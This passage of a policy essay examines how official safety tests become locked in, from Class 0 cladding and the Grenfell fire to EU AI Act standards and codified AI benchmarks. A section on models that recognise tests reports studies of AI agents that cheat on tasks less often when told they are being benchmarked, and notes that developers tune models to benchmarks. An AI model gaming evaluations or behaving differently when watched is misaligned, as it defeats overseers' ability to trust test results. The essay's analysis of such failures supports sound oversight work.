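| 1994 | In a full-scale BRE test, flames on Class 0 sheeting reach the top of a 9-metre rig | No change to Class 0, but BRE develops a standard full-scale test |
| 1999 | A parliamentary committee recommends that cladding be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test | The 2000 guidance accepts the full-scale test as an alternative to Class 0 |
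| 2001–02 | Only 4 of 11 products sold as Class 0 achieve it, and one of the four burns violently at full scale | BRE's results stay unpublished and Class 0 remains |

The committee was responding to a fatal fire at Garnock Court in Scotland. That fire was weak evidence against Class 0, because BRE found that the panels would probably never have achieved the rating. The 1994 experiments were much stronger evidence because they used cladding that was rated Class 0.

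In a 2001 fire test, a panel of aluminium composite material with a polyethylene core exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig. In its 2002 report, BRE noted that the panel had achieved Class 0 but performed very badly in other tests, and said only that this might need further consideration.

BRE's scientists thought it was up to the government to decide what the results meant, but Anthony Burd, the official in charge of the research, seems to have expected BRE to explain them. Brian Martin, who divided his time between BRE and the government, told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that he had considered Class 0 a reasonable form of control. The inquiry concluded that officials had put the results aside and then forgotten them. It found no evidence that they had deliberately ignored a danger they understood.

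On 14 June 2017, a fire spread over the cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The cladding included aluminium composite panels with polyethylene cores.

### When either test will do

By then Britain had accepted a newer European rating alongside Class 0 for 15 years. The European system grades products from A1, the best, to F. One of its main tests burns a specimen 1.5 metres high, built as the corner of a room. This test also represents an indoor fire but is harder to pass. In BRE's experiments, the ACM panel that achieved Class 0 did only well enough for a D.

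In 2002 the government allowed the outer surface of a tall building to meet either Class 0 or European Class B. As with NHTSA's plan to make THOR optional, a product needed to pass only one of the two tests, so adding the new test could make more products eligible but could not exclude any that passed the old one.

Research for the government had shown which products would be affected. Of the 35 Class 0 products it included, 10 achieved A1 or A2 in the European system, 21 achieved B, one C, two D and one E.

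| Rule | Class 0 products accepted |
|---|---|
| Class 0 or Class B | 35 |
| Class B or better only | 31 |
| Class A2 or better only | 10 |

Requiring Class B would exclude four of the 35 products, and requiring A2 would exclude 25. The researchers warned that requiring A2 would severely restrict designers' choice. The government chose B as a compromise between safety and disruption to the market.

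Letting manufacturers choose between the old and new tests for a short period can ease the switch, as it did with the Hybrid III crash-test dummy, but makers of the worst products have the strongest reason to avoid the new test. Its published results may then come mostly from good products, which makes the new test look unnecessary.

The government expected the overlap to last three years but set no end date, and Class 0 remained acceptable for external walls until December 2018. Replacement took 24 years from the 1994 experiments. BRE published its full-scale test in 1998, so lock-in can explain about the last 20 of those years. By contrast, the OECD deleted the classical LD50 guideline in 2002, after accepting three alternatives.

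Other national fire classes lasted longer. According to the housing ministry (MHCLG) in *Circular 03/2024* (2024), guidance that still included the national classes for how materials react to fire lost its approval on 2 March 2025. Specification Online's *Approved Document B changes seek to simplify fire standards* (2024) quotes the government as saying that industry seldom used the national classes, although some sectors still relied on them. The separate national classes for fire resistance, which use furnace tests, will remain until 2 September 2029. MHCLG's *Circular 05/2024* (2024) explains that projects already in progress can continue under the old rules if they are far enough along by March 2030. Construction Management's *National classes fire testing standards permanently abolished* reports that the building safety minister said the withdrawals were "ending a long period of dual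 specification".

Withdrawing Class 0 on schedule might not have kept the panels off Grenfell Tower. The same product had achieved a European rating of Class B when riveted flat to a wall, but it did much worse when folded into hanging trays called cassettes, as at Grenfell. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the manufacturer, Arconic, had concealed how dangerous the cassettes were. A rule that accepted only the European rating would have helped only if someone had checked the panels in the form builders would use.

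### The case for stable tests

A stable test lets buyers and regulators compare products made years apart, and it lets others check a manufacturer's claims. BRE could repeat the tests behind the Class 0 rating, so it could show that seven of the 11 products did not qualify for it. If every manufacturer had used its own method, BRE would have had no common rating to check.

Even crude tests can help raise minimum performance. Charles Kahane of NHTSA estimated in 2015 that safety technologies associated with US vehicle standards had saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. He estimated how much each technology reduced the risk of death, then calculated how many more people would have died without it.

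Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's total, so the simple tests of belt parts in Standard 209 were enough to support one of the most successful safety devices in history. But Kahane counted lives saved by the technologies, some of which carmakers had introduced before any standard required them. Laws requiring people to wear belts also contributed. The total doesn't show how many lives the tests saved, or whether better tests would have saved more.

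Defenders also argue that routine testing pays for laboratories that later develop better methods. This is plausible, since the same furnaces, instruments and technicians can serve both purposes. In the furniture and cladding cases, however, governments provided most of the money for the better tests. CPSC paid for the chairs it burned at a federal laboratory, and the British government funded BRE's work on full-scale tests.

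A newer test can have arbitrary features too. Under BRE's full-scale method, cladding failed if sensors at certain heights stayed above 600 °C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes. The scientists who wrote the method could not give the Grenfell Tower Inquiry a precise basis for these limits. The limits seem to have come from discussion among experts, much as the 1918 fire curve did. The method was still a clear improvement, because it tested the whole wall system and exposed a danger that Class 0 had missed.

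### Where crowding out is most likely

TB 117 and Class 0 probably reduced the use of better tests, though neither stopped scientists from developing them. A company that makes a product safer has to recover the extra cost, which is difficult if the official test can't detect the improvement. Californian furniture makers faced this problem with fire barriers. Carmakers face it less often, because a good crash rating can attract buyers even when the law requires less.

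Crowding out is also more likely when manufacturers can choose between the old test and the new one. The draft European standard for bicycle helmets, for example, adds an angled drop but keeps the straight ones, so a manufacturer can't avoid the new test by passing the old one. Requiring both costs more, which may be hard to justify if the old test has become redundant. A fixed end date for the old test avoids that permanent cost.

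Keeping test results secret makes the problem worse. If BRE had published its 2002 results, architects, insurers and fire brigades could have objected to ACM cladding even while the official guidance allowed it. Severe cladding fires are rare, so a dangerous product can stay in use for years before an accident reveals the flaw in its test.

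## Could European standards lock in early AI tests?

Class 0 and California's foam test had been in force for years before researchers showed how misleading they could be. European standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are at a much earlier stage. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that could seriously harm people, and standards bodies are still writing the technical details. The first of their standards, which gained legal effect in October 2026, contains no test of an AI system, so Europe has no AI test to lock in yet. But the Act gives companies strong reasons to keep using whatever tests later standards prescribe.

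### From a legal requirement to a standard

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, policing and biometrics (for example, identifying people by their faces). Others are parts of products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the requirements cover subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states the requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify how to measure it.

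EU product laws have left such details to standards since 1985. For AI, the route has four steps:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards. It first did so in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced the request with an updated one in 2025.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on drafts, but they don't write the text and have no vote.
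3. The Commission assesses each finished standard against the Act and its own request.
4. If the standard is satisfactory, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

Once a standard is cited, a system that meets it has a presumption of conformity. *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits this presumption to the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose an authority suspects that a recruitment system rejects too many qualified women. If the system's maker followed a cited standard on the subject, the authority has to show that the system still breaks the law.

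### Why a voluntary standard can bind

A company that uses its own method instead of a harmonised standard does not get the presumption that its system complies, and must show compliance in technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Act's explicit duty to "duly justify" an alternative method applies to companies that depart from "common specifications", which the Commission can write itself when standards are missing.

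Departing from a standard has a more tangible drawback for some systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who must check that a system complies, and the 2026 amendment to the Act kept this approach for AI in other regulated products.

| Kind of system | Company applies cited standards in full | Company departs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Can check the system itself or use an outside assessor | Must use an outside assessor |
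| Other systems in Annex III | Checks the system itself | Checks the system itself |
| Products whose own EU law lets makers who apply standards avoid an outside assessor | Can still avoid one | Must use one |

A maker of biometric systems that departs from even part of a standard can no longer choose to avoid an outside assessment. Suppose a standard prescribes an accuracy test that costs €20,000, a better test costs €30,000 and an outside assessment costs €100,000. Running both tests costs €50,000, but replacing the prescribed test with the better one costs €130,000 because the company must then pay for the outside assessment. A careful company would therefore run both tests, and a less careful one would run only the prescribed test. The better test could still be used, but even companies that knew the prescribed test was flawed would keep running it.

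Makers of Annex III systems outside biometrics have less incentive to follow a standard. The maker of a recruitment system checks its own product whether or not it follows one, so it gains only the presumption of conformity. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these systems.

### A management standard, but no model test

CEN and CENELEC adopted their first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came about three years after the Commission's first request, but only three months after the standard was adopted.

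EN 18286 covers the quality management system that the Act requires of companies that provide high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. An auditor could use it to check how a company organises its work, but not to measure how often a face-recognition system confuses two people.

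ISO and IEC had already published an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Adopting it would have been quicker, but the Commission judged it unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall aims differed from the Act's. The Commission therefore does not automatically accept whichever standard comes first.

The standards that come closest to testing were still being drafted in summer 2026. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), a notice from Serbia's standards body, describes the draft on accuracy and robustness as setting "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning they apply across many kinds of AI. Comments on that draft closed in Serbia on 6 January 2026. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list, shows 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 under development. The published ones include reports on subjects such as environmental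 sustainability, so the number is a poor measure of how much of the Act the standards cover.

### Speeding up the drafting

The standards were originally due in August 2025. That October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then make final comments on these drafts before a public consultation, called the enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without the usual formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

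In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Leon Smith reports heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. He attributes the dispute to a conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. In response to concerns about openness, CEN and CENELEC said that any national member or interested party could still take part in the enquiry.

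Lock-in depends most on how enquiry comments are handled. Suppose a laboratory points out during the enquiry that a robustness test misses a common kind of failure. If enough members approve the draft anyway, the test could gain legal effect with a flaw the whole committee knows about. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication, which would help, but that does not set a deadline for finishing it. The small drafting group is a lesser worry, because many good standards start with a few authors. It does favour people who can attend often, and consumer groups and trade unions have told the Commission that the length and cost of standards work make it hard for them to contribute.

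### New dates for the law

The delays also changed the law. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that in late 2025 the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were in place. Public protection would then have depended on how quickly private committees worked. The final amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set fixed dates instead.

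| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

If the remaining standards are late again, the duties will now apply without them unless lawmakers change the dates a second time. Biometric companies would then have to use outside assessors, because they would have no complete set of standards to follow.

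A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can also generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company could therefore gain by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Software usually changes more often than a wall or a helmet, so the exemption may not last long for many AI systems.

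### Who can see how the standards are made?

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. It argued that large technology companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the European Commission should publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Commission replied in February 2026 that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. Those shares don't show who has the most influence, because a company can send a few experts to every meeting while an academic attends only some.

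In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so. The Commission can act on these suggestions without a new law.

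Standards would be easier to correct if committees published the reasons for their choices. The temperatures in the 1918 fire curve, for example, have no recorded justification. If JTC 21 chooses a 2% error limit because three companies could already meet it, later researchers should be able to find that out, so that they can challenge the limit without first working out whether it rests on evidence they haven't seen.

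### Changing a standard that turns out to be wrong

The ordinary remedy for a flawed standard is a new edition. The Commission cites a particular edition, here EN 18286:2026, so a revised text needs a new assessment and citation before it can give the presumption of conformity. These checks have become more thorough since 2016, when the EU's highest court stressed the Commission's responsibility for overseeing standards. They should catch more mistakes, but they also add work to every correction.

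Some standards under other product laws are outdated. For example, EN 1078, the standard for bicycle helmets, still lacks a rotation test. Such examples do not provide a reliable estimate of how common outdated standards are.

If a flaw is too serious to wait for a new edition, a national government or the European Parliament can raise a formal objection. The Commission then keeps the citation, restricts it or withdraws it. A researcher or a consumer group cannot object directly and must persuade a government or the Parliament to act.

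Withdrawal removes the bad test without supplying a better one. For a biometric system, it could also force every maker to hire an outside assessor at once, which would give the industry a reason to defend the old standard. A restriction is less disruptive because, under Article 43, an outside assessor then has to examine only the part of the system's compliance that the restricted section covers. The Commission did something similar with vacuum cleaners in 2014, when it cited a standard but left out one disputed test.

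The Commission would probably have to withdraw an outdated standard's citation from the Official Journal before it could replace the standard with common specifications. It can adopt common specifications only if no cited standard covers the same requirements and none is expected within a reasonable time. The standards bodies must also have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, ignored part of the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications on AI and was considering guidance to fill the gaps instead.

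The 2026 amendment adds another obstacle by requiring the Commission to request further standards that help companies meet the AI Act and other product laws together. The amendment's preamble says these should build on the standards already cited under the AI Act. If an early accuracy test has a flaw, standards for several industries could copy it, and correcting the original would not automatically correct the copies. American hearing protection rules became tied together in this way when workplace regulation came to rely on EPA's label.

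Tests are also easier to change for AI than for fire doors or crash dummies, because AI products don't last as long. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so old approvals lose their value sooner. In the earlier example of two test methods, manufacturers replaced ten of 100 products a year, and switching to the better method paid for itself only in year 14. With 50 replacements a year, it would do so in year 4. This assumes that the cost of switching comes mainly from old approvals. Laboratories could still lose the value of equipment they had built or data they had collected for the old test.

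### A fixed test or a justified choice

A standard can prescribe one test for every company or require each company to choose a suitable test and defend the choice. Suppose two companies make gates that open when a camera recognises an employee's face, and the standard allows the gates to wrongly reject at most 2% of employees.

| Gate | Wrong rejections in bright light | Wrong rejections in dim light |
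|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 8% |
| B | 1.5% | 1.8% |

If the standard prescribes bright light, both gates pass and A looks three times better. Its maker can keep improving the bright-light result while employees still queue at the gate in a dark car park. A standard that requires companies to test in the lighting where customers will use the gate could expose the problem. But A's maker might argue that its customers will install better lights, and an authority would need the expertise to disagree. If A's maker also tested 200 young office workers and B's tested 5,000 people of all ages, nobody could fairly compare their figures.

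The Commission's checklist for assessing standards favours fixed tests. It calls for text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that make compliance objectively verifiable. The American court that rejected an early crash dummy in 1972 applied similar criteria. The checklist also calls for tests to be appropriate, which is harder to verify.

A standard that lets companies justify their own choice of test can still prevent arbitrary choices. It could require the darkest lighting that customers are likely to have, a minimum number of people of different ages, and a record detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test. Companies would have to change the test as cameras improved or customers began using the gates in new places, without waiting for a new edition of the standard. But somebody has to check the companies' reasoning. Most makers of Annex III systems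 will check it themselves, so this kind of standard is easier to abuse in hiring, for instance, than in biometrics with an outside assessor.

The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. The accuracy and robustness draft refers to high-level requirements, which suggests that it leaves companies considerable freedom. That would reduce the risk of locking in a particular test, but it might also make it less clear what a system has to achieve.

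### The case for an imperfect early standard

Delaying standards also has drawbacks. According to the 2026 amendment, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, and countries could otherwise apply the rules differently. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) argues that well-designed standards reduce legal uncertainty and spare companies from developing their own expensive solutions. Small companies probably benefit most, because they can't afford a team to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means. People who apply for a job or pass a police camera also wait another 16 months for the Act's high-risk protections.

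Whether a crude test is better than none depends on how long it delays a good one. Suppose 100 unsafe systems would reach the market each year. A crude test available now would stop 50 of them, while a good test available in two years would stop 90. Adopting the crude test now would stop 100 unsafe systems over those two years. But if companies and laboratories then resist the change, each extra year with the crude test would let through 40 systems that the good test would have stopped. The crude test does more good than harm as long as it delays the good one by less than two and a half years.

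Class 0 and the classical LD50 both stayed in use long after better tests were available. Outdated AI tests could be replaced sooner if the committee keeps its promise to start revising the standards as soon as they are published, and if someone sets a deadline for finishing the revision.

A vague standard is a risky compromise between a crude test and no test. Once the Commission has cited it, a company that meets it has the presumption of conformity, however little the standard demands. An authority that suspects harm then has to prove its case without an agreed measurement. With a crude but specific test, the authority could at least check the company's figures by repeating the test, as British researchers did with products sold as Class 0.

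## What do these cases predict for codified AI evaluations?

Governments have already written several measurements of AI into laws, codes and guidance, and European standards are still in preparation. Most AI evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. An unusually specific Chinese safety standard sets minimum numbers of questions and pass rates, while European and American documents mostly leave the choice of test to developers. The history of fire curves, crash dummies and smoking machines gives some idea of which AI measurements will outlast their usefulness, although AI differs in important ways from the products they test.

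### What the rules measure now

The EU's AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if they pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes a high level of capability, and so systemic risk, when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers usually estimate this number for a language model as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are short pieces of text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

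Anyone with the training records will get roughly the same count of training operations, but that count is only a proxy for what the model can do. Suppose better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 9 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years, and later models could have it while staying below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such models individually, and it can amend the threshold or add benchmarks without going through the full legislative process.

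Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with these duties. It calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and gives examples, such as question sets and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, but doesn't prescribe a named test or a pass mark.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration of AI services that could influence public opinion. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, gender discrimination and invasion of privacy.

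| What the test covers | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% requirement is in the main text, and the other figures are in an appendix of reference methods. The standard doesn't fix the questions, which should change at least once a month.

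Because the tests average scores over so many risks, a model can fail completely on one risk and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about terrorism and extremism, and a bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse needs only 20. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score about 97.5% on harmful content and 96% on refusals, which is enough to pass both tests.

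American guidance is much less specific. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and leaves organisations to choose and document their own measurements. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but did not name any tests.

### Which causes of lock-in carry over

A number in an official document about software is as hard to change as one in a document about steel. The pass rates will stay the same until a new edition changes them, however often Chinese companies replace the questions. The drafting committee had already used these rates in a February 2024 technical document.

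Past results matter to AI developers too. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have little incentive to retire a benchmark on which their models do well, because a new one would interrupt leaderboards and undermine earlier claims. The old benchmark's creators may also defend it to protect their reputations and the tools they built around it.

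Equipment is much less of an obstacle in AI evaluation. A fire laboratory would have to rebuild old walls to test them in a new furnace, but a developer that has kept its old models can run a new benchmark on all of them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and each answer costs 10 cents to produce and grade. Testing 50 models would cost $5,000, while a single new crash dummy can cost more than $1 million. Some AI tests are much more expensive because they involve long tasks or need experts to judge the results. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

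Tuning a product to its test is probably easier for AI than for cars. A carmaker had to find a gearbox setting that suited the driving cycle, but an AI developer can train a model directly on questions like those in the test. This may happen by accident when published questions end up in the training text. It can also be deliberate. San Joaquin and colleagues cite the example of Llama 4, which Meta tuned for conversational benchmarks.

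The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to remove faults, but if the company also uses those questions in the official assessment, a high score mostly shows that it has corrected the model's answers to them.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen had to write special software to detect an emissions test, but a language model can often guess from the wording of a task that it is being tested. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), a laboratory called Neo Research found that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them.

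A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents working on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, so these tests may have made them look less safe than they were.

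Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change the results, but telling them what it measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed the results in opposite directions. The study appeared on the research blog of OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its agents behave well in use.

A smaller experiment found behaviour more like Volkswagen's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this sentence and 7% with it, while the older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task. It doesn't clearly contradict OpenAI's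 study, because the added sentence hinted at what the test measured.

This is a problem for official tests because their purpose is public. If models respond mainly to what they think a test measures, a published safety test gives them the information that most affects their behavior. Regulators can check for this much as German investigators checked diesel cars, by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the result. When adding one sentence makes a model cheat far less often, the lower rate is weak evidence of how the model will behave without that sentence.

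### How quickly benchmarks age

The 1918 fire curve is no less accurate now than when engineers adopted it, but an AI benchmark can become useless within a year because the models improve. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, forecast that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd (2026) acknowledges in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026, even though he had been more optimistic than most forecasters. He also predicted that models would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53% by the end of 2025. A regulator who chose 50% on FrontierMath as a warning level in 2025, expecting several years' notice, would have had about one year.

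A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks with an index from 0 to 1:

saturation = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the best model scores 94%, the fifth-best scores 92% and the standard error is 6.4 percentage points, R is 0.31 and the index is 0.91. The index was 0.7 or more for 29 of the benchmarks, which the researchers count as high saturation.

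That number depends on a debatable choice. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, the researchers based the standard error on the square root of the number of questions, so they treated 1,000 questions as about 32. Counting all 1,000 in the example would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points and the index to 0.05. When they did this for the whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though their ranking changed little. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore less well supported than the finding that some are much more saturated than others.

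Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Even a new benchmark may therefore soon be saturated.

Saturation can be a good sign. If nearly every model passes a valid test of safe behaviour, the models may be safe in that respect, just as almost every car had a strong roof when IIHS dropped its roof test. On a test for a dangerous ability, however, low scores are the reassuring ones, and once every model scores near 100%, the test can no longer show that any of them is harmless.

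A regulator will notice when a capability test has become too easy, because scores reach the maximum. A safety test that models have learned to recognise is more likely to stay in a rule, because its high scores look like success.

### Benchmarks with known faults

AI benchmarks often stay in use after researchers find faults in them, even when no law requires their use. Of the 60 that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or test material that had leaked into training data. Their definition of a problem was broad, and older benchmarks have had more time to attract critics.

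A well-known example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 6.5% of its questions overall and in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A test with a low overall error rate can therefore be very unreliable in a particular subject.

New datasets can have the same faults as older ones. Programmers use bug-localisation tools to find the file that probably contains an error. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) examined five datasets for testing these tools, three popular and two recent, and found that 29% to 44% of the reports were mislabelled. Removing mislabelled reports from one dataset lowered the accuracy of all six tools tested, by 5% to 29%, but did not change their ranking.

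The faulty data were good enough for ranking the tools, and defenders of the fire furnace make the same argument for its ratings. The data would have been less suitable for a pass mark, because a tool that scored 50% on the original data could fall to between about 47% and 35%.

A company can replace a benchmark quickly when it wants to. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls this reversal the most visible example of faults that researchers had pointed out for years. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, so the fault affected at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task properly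 could have scored as low as 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but it was not clearly better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated in July that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Because no rule required SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI was able to stop using it after 18 months. If a regulation had cited the 2024 version, companies might have had to keep reporting scores they knew were misleading. Strictly speaking, this would not yet have been lock-in, because nobody had a proven replacement.

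### Are physical products a misleading analogy?

Unlike a wall or a helmet, an AI system may change between the laboratory and the customer. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists several reasons AI is harder to standardise. The same model can answer the same question differently each time. Its behaviour depends on data that its provider may not control, companies update it frequently, and evaluation methods are still immature.

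These differences don't all make lock-in more likely. Frequent updates reduce the value of old approvals, which removes one reason to keep an old test. Immature methods increase the chance that the first official test will be flawed. Varying answers are a more familiar problem, since two acceptable crash dummies can also give different readings. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories check whether measured properties stay stable when conditions vary within set limits, instead of expecting identical outputs.

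Historians mostly study tests that failed, so the published cases show how lock-in happens but not how likely it is for any particular AI test. The cigarette and car cases are better guides to AI safety tests than the fire curve is, because smokers adjusted their puffs to weak cigarettes and Volkswagen's software detected when a car was in the laboratory, whereas a steel beam can't respond to being tested.

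For many questions, the history of AI benchmarks is better evidence than the history of any physical product. But so far, only older products have a record of what happens after a law requires a particular test for many years.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

If the same mechanisms apply to AI, several things should happen over the next few years:

| Prediction | When to check | Wrong if |
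|---|---|---|
| The EU threshold will still be 10^25 operations | 31 December 2028 | Lawmakers or the Commission have changed or removed it |
| China's three pass rates will stay the same | 1 November 2030 | A new edition has changed any of them |
| Most capability benchmarks named in binding rules in 2027 will be saturated | 31 December 2029 | Half or more score below 0.7 on the index of Akhtar and colleagues |
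| Services that passed China's harmful-content test will do worse on new questions about the same risks | When an independent laboratory first tests at least ten services | The average drop is less than 2 percentage points |
| A comparison like OpenAI's will find a model that behaves worse in real use than in a safety test | 31 December 2027 | Published comparisons find no gap or only the opposite one |

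The first two predictions are the most likely to come true, because they only require that nobody acts. They would not prove lock-in by themselves, since officials might keep a number because it still works well. The third may never be tested, because regulators could keep avoiding named benchmarks.

The fourth prediction is the most useful for distinguishing harmful from harmless persistence. If services did almost as well on new questions, companies would have gained little from tuning, and the old pass rates would do little harm. A large drop would suggest that the official scores had become misleading. The laboratory would have to make the new questions as hard as the old ones, since harder questions would lower scores even without tuning.

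The last prediction is the least certain. OpenAI's study found the opposite gap in all six models. But peralice's experiment suggests that newer models may adjust their behaviour to a test's purpose, and OpenAI has started to track the difference between evaluations and real use.

### Safeguards and their record

Running old and new tests side by side works well if the old one has an end date. Britain set no end date for Class 0, which remained alongside the European cladding rating for 16 years, whereas the OECD deleted the classical LD50 guideline after accepting alternatives. An overlap should take little extra work for AI because developers can run both tests on the same models. Regulators should require both tests during the overlap, or developers will choose whichever is easier to pass.

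Expiry dates are riskier when no replacement test is ready. After a court struck out the J963 dummy, US regulators had to rely on tests of seat-belt parts. Expiry dates can also become a formality, since ASTM committees may reapprove an old standard unchanged. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that the creators of a benchmark decide in advance when to revise or retire it, for instance once the best models become statistically indistinguishable. That criterion suits a benchmark for ranking models better than a pass/fail safety test, which could still be useful when every good model passes.

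Version numbers show which test a model took, but they don't require anyone to adopt a newer one. US crash rules, for example, still cite a parts list from 1998. San Joaquin and colleagues propose combining version numbers with an official list of retired benchmarks, which the EU's AI Office could maintain. The office would explain why it retired each benchmark, name any replacement, and tell developers how to interpret old scores. Companies could appeal, and those selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a set date. Someone would have to keep the list current, though. The EPA didn't revise its hearing-protection label for decades after it phased out funding for its noise office.

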